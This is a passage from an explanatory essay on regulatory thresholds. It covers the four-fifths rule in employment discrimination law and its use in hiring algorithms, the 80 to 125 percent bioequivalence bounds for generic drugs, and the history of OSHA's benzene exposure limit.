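For the same reason, the rule is stricter on selective employers. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 percent of white applicants and 1.5 percent of black applicants with one that hires 90 percent and 73 percent. Only the first falls below four-fifths, but if both hired black applicants at the white rate, the first would hire 5 more of every 1,000 and the second 170 more.

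### The test that courts preferred

The Supreme Court had endorsed a different approach in 1977, a year before the Guidelines. *Castaneda v. Partida* concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79 percent of residents were Mexican American. Over 11 years, 339 of the 870 people summoned were Mexican American, compared with about 688 expected from random selection. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance usually moves such a count, was about 12, so the shortfall was roughly 29 standard deviations. The Court remarked that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Two standard deviations corresponds roughly to the 5 percent significance level.

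The Court applied this test to employment a few months later, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. A school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were black. If the relevant labour market included the city, where many more teachers were black, the expected number was 62 and the gap exceeded six standard deviations. If it left the city out, the expected number was 23 and the gap was less than two. The result depended on which labour market was used, so the justices sent the case back for a lower court to decide which was right.

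The two tests can easily disagree, as they do in every row here:

| Hired from group A | Hired from group B | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 405 of 1,000 | 0.81 | 4.3 |
| 990 of 1,000 | 960 of 1,000 | 0.97 | 4.3 |

The second row is an example Raghavan and Kim use to show that a disparity is stronger evidence with 200 applicants than with 20. That's true, but even with 200 applicants the gap is less than two standard deviations.

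Judges have mostly preferred the significance test. Raghavan and Kim cite a 1988 Supreme Court opinion describing the four-fifths ratio as no "more than a rule of thumb for the courts", and several appeals courts have refused to treat it as decisive. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove disparate impact. In a 2021 case that Watkins and Chen describe, the court held that an employer's compliance with the four-fifths rule was no defence.

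But significance tests have the opposite weakness, because a large employer can fail one over a small difference. A company that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women is 2.8 standard deviations from parity, even though the ratio of its hiring rates is 0.96. Courts therefore tend to look at both the size of a difference and its statistical significance, and to use judgement where the two conflict, which an agency with 80,000 cases doesn't have time to do.

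### Balancing the totals

Employers had a strong reason to stay above four-fifths, since validating a test is technical and expensive. One easy way was to keep a test that screened out minority applicants and make up for it by hiring enough of the minority applicants who passed. Some employers had done this, according to the agencies' 1978 notice. It kept their overall ratio above four-fifths, but the people the test had wrongly rejected were still not hired.

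The agencies largely accepted this. Under their "bottom line" policy, they would usually take no action over one part of a hiring process if the process as a whole met the ratio. They wanted to spend their limited resources on employers whose overall process fell below it. They also noted that the courts had not yet settled the legal question.

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), black state employees sued after failing a written test required for promotion to supervisor. The test was passed by 54 percent of black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 black candidates and 35 of the 259 white ones, so the promotion rate for black candidates was 1.7 times the rate for white candidates. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this overall result, or "bottom line", did not excuse a discriminatory test, because the law protects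 individuals and not just the group they belong to. The bottom-line policy nevertheless remained in the EEOC's regulations, including the 2024 edition.

Some employment services had evened out test results another way, by ranking test-takers only against others of their own race. Congress banned this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which made it illegal to adjust scores, or to use different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

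An employer can still raise the ratio by lowering the cutoff for everyone. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. If 10 percent of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio is 0.37. At 50 percent it is 0.62, and at 90 percent it is 0.87. The employer can therefore pass the four-fifths test with a lenient first stage, then choose from the top of the same ranking at the interview stage. Raghavan and Kim warn about this with hiring algorithms, which usually produce scores while the user sets the cutoff.

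### Tuning hiring software

Software companies now sell models that score job applicants, and many test their models against the four-fifths ratio before release. In the usual procedure, as Raghavan and Kim describe it, a developer trains a model, measures selection rates by group, removes the data that contribute most to any large difference, and rebuilds the model until it passes. Developers can also automate this by setting the training algorithm to find the most accurate model whose ratio is at least 0.8.

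Vendors present this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, and it may be, but it also makes lawsuits harder to bring. Vendors can also manipulate the test, because they choose the applicants used in it. Adding well-qualified people from a group that the model tends to reject raises that group's selection rate in the test without changing how the model treats real applicants. Even without manipulation, a result from New York may not hold in Atlanta, where different people apply.

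A model that picks applicants at random will pass the ratio if there are enough of them, so passing is little evidence that a model is any good. But Raghavan and Kim point out that developers can often find several models that are about equally accurate but differ widely in how they treat each group. Pressure to meet the ratio can lead a company to look for a fairer one, and this strategic behavior would have a good result. The ratio also doesn't depend on past performance reviews, which may be biased. Raghavan and Kim recommend that audits before release keep such tests and also check whether the model is equally accurate for each group.

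Economists could look for clustering at 0.8 by plotting the ratios of thousands of employers, as Brodeur and colleagues did with p-values. However, most of those ratios are in employers' own files, which the agencies see only when they investigate. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring algorithms, but that policy resulted in the "null compliance" mentioned earlier. The evidence of strategic behaviour at 0.8 therefore comes largely from descriptions of what employers and vendors do, which can't show how common such behaviour is.

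### A trigger mistaken for the law

Some of this tuning rests on a misunderstanding. In 2015, the computer scientist Michael Feldman and colleagues defined a dataset as having "disparate impact" if one group's rate of good outcomes was 0.8 or less of the majority group's. Watkins and Chen argue that this turned a regulator's screening device into a definition of discrimination. Feldman's definition leaves out the agencies' exceptions and the employer's chance to justify the practice. It also compares each group with the majority, while the agencies compared it with whichever group had the highest rate. A ratio of exactly 0.8 counts as disparate impact under Feldman's definition but was acceptable in the agencies' 1979 example.

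Watkins and Chen examined seven software tools that check models for bias, and found that six suggested an 80 percent threshold. One tool's documentation called it "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Another applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, such as false positive rates, and a third used the ratio for mortgages, although US fair-lending regulations don't mention it. Microsoft's Fairlearn offered no threshold. At least one data scientist using Fairlearn looked elsewhere for one, found 80 percent in IBM's tool, and used that.

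Watkins and Chen concede that it is hard to prove the tools adopted 0.8 because of the paper by Feldman and colleagues, who wrote that they chose the number for "notational convenience only". They also concede that they had no data on whether the tools had harmed anyone. Their legal point is still sound, given how courts have treated the ratio, and a company that relies on 0.8 as proof of compliance is taking a risk.

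### The Guidelines since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. The order's stated reason was that the doctrine all but forces employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid liability. The employers who adjusted their totals in the 1970s lend this some support, although an employer can also respond by validating its test or finding a better one. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine as one of the few existing protections against AI systems that reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain.

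The EEOC has since shifted its attention to intentional discrimination, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission of Affirmative Action*. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the Guidelines' treatment of disparate impact and validation conflicts with the Civil Rights Act. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, as the law firm NT Lakis reported in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In the same month the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforces. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its guidance on screening by arrest and conviction records, the kind of screening it had used in 1979 to explain why the ratio wasn't decisive.

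The EEOC also plans to rescind the Guidelines. It sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The commission had apparently not issued a final rule by early December. According to the commission's summary of the plan, rescission would not affect how other agencies interpret the Guidelines.

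The dispute is about whether unequal selection rates should trigger scrutiny at all. Hardly anyone in it has proposed a different number, and California's figure has stayed the same for 54 years. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so rejected applicants could still sue if the Guidelines were rescinded. Their lawyers already rely mainly on significance tests.

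## The 80 to 125 percent bounds for generic drugs

Drug regulators also use an 80 percent ratio when they decide whether a generic drug is close enough to the original to replace it. They combine the ratio with a statistical test, as some members of California's hiring panel had wanted.

Under a 1984 US law, a generic company has to show that its product is "bioequivalent" to the original drug, meaning that the same ingredient reaches the bloodstream at about the same rate and in about the same amount. It doesn't have to repeat the clinical trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. This approach assumes that two products with matching blood levels will have matching effects, as Davit, Nwakama and colleagues (2009) explain in *Comparing Generic and Innovator Drugs*, a review by FDA staff. In 2008, generics accounted for 69 percent of US prescriptions but 16 percent of spending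 on them.

### What the test measures

Most studies enrol 24 to 36 healthy adults. Each volunteer takes one dose of the generic and, on another occasion, one dose of the original. Staff draw blood repeatedly after each dose and plot the drug's concentration against time. The area under the curve (AUC) measures total exposure, and the highest point (Cmax) is the peak concentration. Too little exposure may make a generic ineffective, and too much may make it unsafe.

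Both measures are proxies for the drug's effect on patients. Researchers use healthy volunteers because illness would add variation unrelated to the tablets, and they compare each volunteer's two results for much the same reason.

For both AUC and Cmax, statisticians divide the generic's average by the original's and calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the true ratio. The generic passes only if both intervals lie entirely between 0.80 and 1.25.

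The bounds are 20 points below and 25 points above 100 percent because 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.80. If a generic delivers 80 percent as much drug as the original, the original delivers 125 percent as much as the generic. The natural logarithms of the two bounds, −0.223 and +0.223, are equally far from zero. Statisticians analyse the logarithms because differences in blood concentration tend to multiply rather than add.

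The bounds apply to the ends of the interval, so the average has to be well inside them. A generic that truly delivered 80 percent of the original's exposure would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing. Many people misread the rule as letting a generic deliver 20 percent less or 25 percent more than the original. NPS MedicineWise, an Australian organisation that advises on medicines, rebuts a version of this belief in which the two products can vary by 45 percent.

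### A worked example

Suppose 24 volunteers take both products and the observed ratio is 1.05. The width of the interval depends on within-person variability, or how much one person's blood levels change from dose to dose of the same product. If this variability is 20 percent, the logarithms have a standard deviation (s) of about 0.198, and the uncertainty in the log of the ratio is:

standard error = s × √(2/24) = 0.057

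With 24 volunteers, a 90 percent confidence interval extends 1.72 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The logarithm of the average ratio, 1.05, is 0.049, so the interval runs from −0.049 to 0.147, which converts back to ratios of 0.95 and 1.16. The generic passes because both ratios are between 0.80 and 1.25. If the variability is 40 percent, the interval is 0.87 to 1.27 and the generic fails, even though the average is the same.

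| Within-person variability | Interval when the observed ratio is 1.05 | Result | Observed ratios that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 to 1.10 | Pass | 0.84 to 1.19 |
| 20% | 0.95 to 1.16 | Pass | 0.88 to 1.13 |
| 30% | 0.91 to 1.21 | Pass | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| 40% | 0.87 to 1.27 | Fail | 0.97 to 1.03 |

The popular belief is therefore closest to the truth for drugs with very steady blood levels, where an average difference of 19 percent could pass. For a highly variable drug, even a 5 percent difference can fail. The company can fix this by enrolling more volunteers. With 30 instead of 24, the product in the last row would narrowly pass at the same observed ratio.

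### How regulators arrived at the test

In the 1960s, US regulators mostly checked whether a generic contained the right amount of the right ingredient. *Bioequivalence* (Carpenter and Tobbell, 2011), a history of the concept, describes how brand-name manufacturers campaigned against generics by arguing that this check was not enough. The manufacturers were protecting their sales, but they had some good evidence. In 1967, Parke-Davis reported that some generic versions of its antibiotic chloramphenicol entered the blood at very different rates from its own product, and the FDA took several of them off the market.

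In 1971, Finnish researchers found large differences between two preparations of digoxin, a heart drug whose toxic dose is not far above its effective dose. BEBAC, the website of the Austrian bioequivalence consultant Helmut Schütz, quotes a former FDA official who described an American digoxin manufacturer mixing its ingredients by rolling a drum across the floor. The drug content of its tablets ranged from 10 to 156 percent. Original manufacturers had problems too. When the maker of the epilepsy drug phenytoin changed the filler in its capsules from calcium sulphate to lactose, patients suddenly absorbed too much of the drug.

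After a conference in 1971, the FDA began requiring that a generic's average AUC be within 20 percent of the original's. According to the same official, staff at first measured the area by cutting the curve out of paper and weighing it.

The FDA's "75/75 rule" was meant to deal with the large variation between people that an average can hide. *History lessons* (2019), a forum post by Schütz, quotes the wording that the agency proposed for certain antidepressants in 1978, which required at least 75 percent of volunteers to get more than 75 percent as much of the drug from the generic as from the original. A later version also set a ceiling of 125 percent. But the rule put no limit on the remaining volunteers. In an example on BEBAC, a generic passes because nine of twelve people are within the range, even though the other three get 54 to 77 percent more of the drug from it than from the original.

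The FDA also tested whether the two averages differed significantly at the 5 percent level, and treated a p-value above 0.05 as a pass, so noisier studies were more likely to pass. Schütz compared three generic versions of phenytoin with the original, and the reviewers of his paper insisted on a significance test. One generic delivered 34 percent more of the drug on average, but the p-value was 0.15, so it counted as equivalent. It would fail under the modern rule because its interval would run from 96 to 203 percent.

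In precise studies, by contrast, a generic could fail because of a small difference. With 24 volunteers and only 5 percent variability, a generic 4 percent above the original would be "significantly different" and would fail.

The FDA's "power approach" also required the study to have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference. That excluded the noisiest studies, but precise ones could still fail over trivial differences. Some highly variable drugs could not pass, however similar the averages were.

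In 1987 the FDA statistician Donald Schuirmann published a comparison of the power approach with a better method, the "two one-sided tests", which reverses the burden of proof. The company must reject two assumptions, each at the 5 percent level: that its product is unacceptably weak, and that it is unacceptably strong. Passing both tests is equivalent to having a 90 percent confidence interval that lies wholly inside the bounds. Since a product can't be both too weak and too strong, the chance of approving a bad one is at most 5 percent.

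### Where the numbers came from

The upper bound was originally 120 percent. In 1998 Peter Bonate, a scientist at a drug company, asked an email list for the scientific basis of the 80 to 125 rule. An FDA statistician replied with a passage from the agency's July 1992 guidance (*Bioequivalence question*). On a logarithmic scale, a generic was most likely to pass bounds of 80 and 120 if it delivered about 98 percent as much of the drug as the original. Raising the upper bound to 125 made an exact match the most likely to pass.

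This argument requires symmetrical bounds, but 83 to 120 would have been just as symmetrical. According to BEBAC, some experts wanted to keep the ceiling at 120, and others wanted to keep the total width at 40 points, which gives bounds of about 82 to 122. Supporters of 80 to 125 argued that the lower bound had worked well, and they liked the round numbers. Regulators chose the most lenient of the three options.

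The FDA statistician's reply did not explain the 80 percent figure. Davit and colleagues attribute it to a decision by FDA medical experts that, for most drugs, a 20 percent difference in blood concentration would not matter clinically. They cite the FDA's own list of approved drugs for this, not a clinical study. The pharmacologist Lewis Sheiner gave Bonate much the same explanation, but introduced it with "As I understand it". Schütz calls the 20 percent figure arbitrary and says any other figure would be too.

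Carpenter and Tobbell say in a note that the American standard owed much to Canada, which began accepting generics with 80 to 120 percent of the original's availability in the early 1970s. The FDA adopted its own 20 percent margin at about the same time, so it's hard to tell how much one country copied the other. By November 1973 Canada had abandoned the range because studies had shown that 80 percent was dangerously low for some drugs and 120 percent was toxic for others. Officials decided to set a range for each drug instead, which was sounder but took more work. By 1991 Canada was using a general range of 80 to 125 percent, as Schütz noted in another forum post.

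### How close approved generics are

Davit and colleagues checked how the rule had worked by collecting 2,070 studies of generics that the FDA approved between 1996 and 2007. The average difference between generic and original was 4.35 percent for Cmax and 3.56 percent for AUC. In nearly 98 percent of the studies, the AUCs differed by less than 10 percent. The most extreme ratios were 0.86 and 1.16 for AUC, and 0.83 and 1.18 for Cmax. *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations*, which covered 120 later studies, found similar average differences of 4.5 percent for AUC and 5.1 percent for Cmax.

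So generic companies have not been designing products that barely pass. They have little reason to, since a product near the threshold would need a much larger study and would still often fail. But these figures can't rule out clustering near the threshold, because the threshold applies to the ends of the confidence interval and the review reported averages.

The review also covered only studies that had passed. It can't show that a 20 percent difference is harmless, because hardly any approved generic differed by that much. Clinical comparisons are better evidence that the system as a whole works. Davit and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 47 studies of heart and circulation drugs, in which generics and originals had similar results on nearly every outcome.

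Doctors have objected most to generic substitution when a small change in dose can do harm. The American Academy of Neurology opposes switching epilepsy patients to a generic without their doctor's approval, because some patients have had seizures after a switch. The American Society of Transplantation wants generic versions of anti-rejection drugs clearly labelled. In Israel, some of the 975 patients who switched to a generic form of the blood thinner warfarin needed higher doses afterwards. A US health plan that followed 182 patients through a similar switch found no significant changes.

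The FDA responds that a patient's blood levels vary more from missed doses and other medicines than from a change of manufacturer. Davit and colleagues also found that none of the 49 studies in which AUC differed by more than 10 percent involved an epilepsy drug, an anti-rejection drug or any other drug with a narrow safe range. This is fairly reassuring about switching from the original to a generic, but less so about switching between generics, which companies compare with the original but not usually with each other. If one generic delivers 90 percent of the original's exposure and another delivers 110 percent, a patient who switches from the first to the second gets 22 percent more of the drug. NPS MedicineWise considers it very unlikely that two approved generics would fail a direct comparison, and it is probably right in most cases, given the small average differences.

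### Wider and narrower limits

Regulators have kept the general bounds since 1992 but made exceptions for particular kinds of drug. The larger exception is for "highly variable" drugs, whose within-person variability is 30 percent or more. They make up about a fifth of the generics that companies submit. *Implementation of a Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence Approach* (Davit, Chen and colleagues, 2012), another paper by FDA staff, calculates how many volunteers a standard study needs for an 80 percent chance of passing when the true ratio is 1.05. It needs 38 if variability is 30 percent and 132 if variability is 60 percent. Some highly variable original drugs could not pass a study of modest size even when compared with themselves.

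Davit, Chen and colleagues argue that wider limits are safe for these drugs, because patients in the original trials did well despite large swings in their blood levels. The FDA therefore lets the limits widen in proportion to the original's variability, which researchers measure by giving each volunteer the original twice. Europe's regulator adopted its own version in 2010, but only for Cmax and only up to a variability of 50 percent. Under both systems, the observed ratio itself must still be between 0.80 and 1.25. The formulas give these limits:

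| Variability of the original | US limits, AUC and Cmax | European limits, Cmax only |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.80 to 1.25 | 0.80 to 1.25 |
| 31% | 0.76 to 1.31 | 0.79 to 1.26 |
| 40% | 0.71 to 1.41 | 0.75 to 1.34 |
| 50% | 0.66 to 1.52 | 0.70 to 1.43 |
| 60% | 0.61 to 1.64 | 0.70 to 1.43 |

The generic that failed earlier with an interval of 0.87 to 1.27 would fit within either set of limits at 40 percent.

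The American formula creates a new threshold at about 30 percent variability. A company that measures 31 percent gets noticeably wider limits than one that measures 29 percent, while the European limits widen from the usual 80 to 125 percent without a jump. The academic critics Endrenyi and Tothfalusi calculated that near the American threshold, the risk of approving a product outside the usual bounds is well above 5 percent. The FDA replied that wider limits are justified once the true variability passes about 25 percent. Its reviewers also compare the measured variability with data from other studies of the drug, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from a lucky or careless measurement.

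Regulators have tightened the limits for drugs with a narrow safe range. Europe generally requires 0.90 to 1.11 for AUC. The FDA scales its limits to the original drug's variability, which gives the same range when the variability is 10 percent. It also requires the product to pass the ordinary 80 to 125 percent test. Such limits can keep generics off the market. When NPS MedicineWise wrote its guide, Australia had no generic versions of digoxin or phenytoin.

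In 2024 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators agree on common technical rules, adopted a guideline called M13A. It keeps the 80 to 125 percent bounds for ordinary tablets and capsules, and leaves highly variable and narrow-range drugs to a later guideline, M13C.

### Submitting every study

For decades, a company could run several studies of the same product and send the FDA only one that passed. Suppose a generic's true ratio is 1.25, so it has a 5 percent chance of passing any one study. The chance that at least one study passes is 23 percent if the company runs five and 40 percent if it runs ten. The same problem arises whenever companies test their own products and choose which results to report, as AI developers could with evaluations.

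The FDA proposed to end this practice in the *Federal Register* (2003). It described a company that ran an additional study before applying for approval but did not submit it. The FDA learned of the study only after approving the drug. It decided that the drug's equivalence was questionable, and the company withdrew the drug at the FDA's request. The agency said it knew of no harm to patients from unsubmitted studies.

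The final rule appeared in the *Federal Register* (2009) and took effect that July. It requires companies to submit every bioequivalence study of the formulation they want to sell, including studies of versions that differ only slightly. They may send summaries of the studies they don't rely on, which limits the extra work for them and the FDA. If a company leaves a study out, the FDA can refuse to accept the application.

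A failed study doesn't automatically rule out approval, and it shouldn't, because a study with an 80 percent chance of passing a good generic will fail it one time in five. The FDA considers how many people took part, whether the formulation differed slightly and whether the laboratory made mistakes. The company has to explain why the failure doesn't undermine its case.

By 2012 the agency had reviewed 205 failed studies under the rule, according to Davit, Chen and colleagues. Highly variable drugs accounted for 45 percent of them, more than twice their share of applications. In 41 of the 45 applications for those drugs, the company later passed by enrolling more volunteers in a study of the same design. In three others the company switched to the scaled limits, and in only one did it change the product. Most of these failures therefore seem to have come from studies that were too small.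 But the figures leave out generics that companies gave up on, because the FDA still doesn't see failed studies if the company never files an application.

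## Limits on exposure at work

Officials who limit chemicals in workplace air cannot ethically test carcinogens on workers the way generic drug companies test tablets on volunteers, so they rely on animal experiments and on data on workers who have already fallen ill, usually after breathing far more than a modern limit allows.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets most of these limits. A typical limit caps the average concentration of a substance in the air over an eight-hour shift, in parts per million (ppm). OSHA's best-known dispute was over benzene, a solvent and an ingredient of petrol. The Supreme Court reviewed the evidence in 1980 and wrote that exposure to 20,000 ppm can kill within minutes, and that persistent exposure above 25 to 40 ppm may damage the blood. Benzene also causes leukaemia, and nobody has established a level below which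 it does not.

### From a dose-response curve to a limit

A dose-response curve shows how the risk of harm rises with exposure. For many poisons the body copes with small amounts, so the curve stays at zero until some threshold dose. Officials set a limit by taking the lowest exposure at which studies have found harm and dividing it by a safety factor. In 1978 OSHA described factors of 10 to 100 as customary. Studies have found blood damage from benzene at 25 to 40 ppm, so these factors would give a limit between 0.25 and 4 ppm.

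Limits are harder to set for substances that cause cancer, because a single molecule might in theory cause the mutation that starts a tumour. Scientists on both sides of the benzene dispute agreed that each person probably has a safe level, but that it varies greatly between people and can't be measured. Any exposure might therefore harm somebody in a large workforce.

*Benzene and leukemia* (1987) estimated how much benzene each member of a group of workers had breathed over a career, and compared leukaemia deaths with the number expected in the general population. A worker who breathes 10 ppm for 20 years accumulates 200 "ppm-years". The last column below converts the totals into a constant level over a 45-year career:

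| Total exposure (ppm-years) | Leukaemia deaths, as a multiple of the expected number | Equivalent level over 45 years |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 1.1 | Under 0.9 ppm |
| 40 to 199 | 3.2 | 0.9 to 4.4 ppm |
| 200 to 399 | 12 | 4.4 to 8.9 ppm |
| 400 or more | 66 | 8.9 ppm or more |

The trend is steep, but the table is based on nine leukaemia deaths and provides little evidence about the lowest exposures. Larger studies only partly solve this. Suppose 7 in every 1,000 workers would die of leukaemia without the exposure. Researchers would have to follow nearly 60,000 workers for life to detect one extra death per 1,000 at the 5 percent significance level with 80 percent power.

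Officials therefore extend the curve downwards from high exposures, and the result depends on the shape they assume. Suppose a substance causes 100 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at 100 ppm:

| Assumed shape of the curve | Extra deaths per 1,000 at 10 ppm | Extra deaths per 1,000 at 1 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through zero | 10 | 1 |
| Proportional to the square of the dose | 1 | 0.01 |
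| No effect below 20 ppm | 0 | 0 |

All three curves give the same risk at 100 ppm, so evidence from that level can't show which is right. A straight line also has no natural point at which to set the limit. An official has to decide, as a matter of policy, what risk is acceptable, then divide it by the risk per ppm, which comes from toxicology. In this example, accepting one death per 1,000 gives a limit of 1 ppm, and accepting one per million gives 0.001 ppm.

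### Where 1 ppm came from

When OSHA began work in 1971, two benzene limits already existed. A standards body had agreed on 10 ppm in 1969, and an association of industrial hygienists recommended 25 ppm. The law required OSHA to use the more protective limit, so it adopted 10 ppm.

In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, saw no reason to change the benzene limit. By August 1976 it considered benzene's link to leukaemia proven and wanted the limit to be as low as possible. Two months later it asked for a limit of 1 ppm.

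NIOSH witnesses later explained that they had first chosen 1 ppm for vinyl chloride, because it was about the lowest level that fairly simple instruments could detect. They thought it suited benzene too, since a lower limit might force employers to remove the traces found in ordinary air, which reach 0.5 ppm in places. They had not determined whether industry could meet it. OSHA had asked its consultants to estimate the cost of the lowest feasible limit, but after NIOSH's request it had them use 1 ppm instead.

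The choice of units also mattered. Mirer (2016), in *More Lessons from Early Warnings*, points out that if OSHA had chosen 1 milligram per cubic metre, an equally round number, the limit would have been about three times stricter.

In 1977 a NIOSH study of two Ohio factories found seven leukaemia deaths among 748 workers, when 1.4 would have been expected. Its interim report estimated the workers' exposure at 15 ppm or less, which suggested that the old limit was deadly. But the estimate relied on a 1946 document that described the air in one factory as "safe", at a time when 100 ppm could be considered safe. Levels at the other factory had reached 1,000 ppm in places. OSHA conceded that it could not link the deaths to any particular exposure.

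OSHA went ahead anyway, under a general policy of reducing exposure to any carcinogen without a proven safe level to the lowest level industry could feasibly achieve. An appeals court blocked an emergency limit of 1 ppm in May 1977, and OSHA issued a permanent one in February 1978. The rule also required employers to measure the air every quarter and offer medical examinations twice a year where exposure was above 0.5 ppm.

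OSHA expected employers to spend about $266 million on equipment to reduce benzene exposure for about 35,000 workers. The first-year cost per protected worker was $1,390 in rubber manufacturing and about $82,000 in refineries that produced benzene.

### One in a thousand and one in a billion

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in July 1980 by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote the main opinion for only a plurality, because the majority could not agree on its reasons. He wrote that the law required workplaces to be safe, but that "safe" did not mean free of all risk. Before lowering a limit, OSHA had to show that exposure at the existing level more likely than not posed a "significant risk", and it had made no such finding about 10 ppm.

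Stevens declined to define a significant risk but gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance that a drink of chlorinated water would cause fatal cancer "clearly could not be considered significant". But a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant, and act on it.

The first example gives the risk from one drink and the second gives the risk from a habit, so their figures, which differ by a factor of a million, aren't directly comparable. Someone who took five drinks of that water a day for 70 years would run a total risk of about 1 in 8,000, which is about an eighth of the risk from petrol vapour. Any numeric risk limit has to specify how much exposure it covers and over what period, and neither example did so fully.

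In dissent, Justice Marshall argued that facts can at most establish how large a risk is, and that whether to tolerate it is a policy decision. Stevens agreed in a footnote. Marshall also feared that when there was little evidence, OSHA would have to wait for deaths or invent a finding of significance. Stevens replied that OSHA had not really tried to estimate the risk. It had dismissed an industry calculation of at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, partly because it thought any increase in cancer was enough to justify the rule. That rate equals about 0.5 deaths per 1,000 workers over a 45-year career.

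OSHA turned the petrol example into a working rule. *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (OSHA, 2014) explains that the agency treats one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. OSHA has never conceded that smaller risks are insignificant, and in a rule on formaldehyde it suggested that a risk of about six in a million might be significant. It also compares the risk with the risks of other jobs, as OSHA (2006) did for hexavalent chromium, which causes lung cancer.

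### The same limit with a risk estimate

In 1987 OSHA brought back the 1 ppm limit, this time with figures for the risk. It estimated that 45 years of exposure at 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 ppm. The old limit of 10 ppm therefore carried about 95 times the benchmark risk, and the new limit would remove about nine-tenths of that risk. The final rule, OSHA's *Benzene* (1987), also capped short-term exposure at 5 ppm.

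These estimates are far higher than industry's earlier one, partly because they assume that a worker breathes the full permitted amount for a whole career, while most benzene workers breathed much less. They may also be somewhat too high because they assume that the added risk from past exposure never fades. *Temporal Variation in the Association between Benzene and Leukemia Mortality*, a later analysis of a group of US workers, found that it does fade with time. Even if the estimate for the old limit of 10 ppm were ten times too high, the risk at that limit would still be well above the benchmark.

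The delay harmed some workers. *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* estimated that between 1978 and 1987 about 9,600 Americans worked in air with 1 to 10 ppm of benzene and another 370 in air with more than 10 ppm.

The new limit of 1 ppm still left a risk ten times the benchmark of one death per 1,000. If risk is proportional to exposure, the benchmark corresponds to about 0.1 ppm, the limit NIOSH recommended. OSHA stopped at 1 ppm because it didn't consider a lower limit feasible. The benchmark therefore determines whether OSHA can act, and what industry can achieve determines the limit. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court confirmed that OSHA need not weigh costs against benefits, so the agency doesn't have to weigh misses against false alarms as the cost formula would. The benzene limit in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations,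 is still 1 ppm.

Other agencies often use a much lower risk level, one in a million. It traces back to a 1961 paper in which the statisticians Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan suggested treating a cancer risk of one in 100 million as "virtual safety". The FDA proposed that figure in 1973 for residues of animal drugs in meat, but relaxed it to one in a million in its final rule in 1977. The agency meant this as a level so low that it needed no further thought. The toxicologist Kathryn Kelly, who traced the figure's history in 1991, found that officials had come to use it as a definition of acceptable risk without any study showing that it was the right one. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency applied it to benzene that factories release into the air. The agency aimed to keep as many neighbours as possible below a lifetime risk of one in a million, and generally accepted up to 1 in 10,000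 for the most exposed person. Benzene workers could legally face a risk about 100 times higher than 1 in 10,000.

### The hygienists' list

OSHA worked out the benzene limit itself, but it copied most of its others. Congress gave the new agency two years to adopt existing standards without the usual procedures. In 1971 OSHA adopted about 400 limits based on a 1968 list from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association despite its name. Britain, West Germany, Japan and Sweden also drew on the association's lists.

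The ACGIH's "threshold limit values" are levels at which it believes nearly all workers can work day after day without harm. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) found that unpublished communications from companies had been important in setting the values for 104 substances, and that for 15 of these the ACGIH cited nothing else. Castleman and Ziem asked for copies of the communications but mostly failed to get them. Their follow-up, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (1994), quoted a 1966 memo in which the chemical company Du Pont stressed the importance of sending the ACGIH data where Du Pont thought a limit was too low.

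Companies often had the only measurements, and their data is not necessarily wrong, so a better test of the limits is whether they protected people. Roach and Rappaport (1990) checked this in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, using the studies of workers and volunteers that the association had cited. In the studies behind the 1976 list, 17 percent of the people who breathed air at or below the limit had suffered the effect in question. For example, the association set 100 ppm for acetaldehyde to prevent eye irritation, but in the study it cited, most of the 12 volunteers had irritated eyes at 50 ppm.

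Roach and Rappaport compared each limit with the exposures reported in the studies behind it. Differences in exposure accounted for 26 percent of the variation in the 1976 limits and 61 percent in the 1986 ones, but how far an exposure was above or below the 1976 limit had almost no relation to how many people it had affected. They concluded that the limits mostly reflected what the committee thought industry could already achieve.

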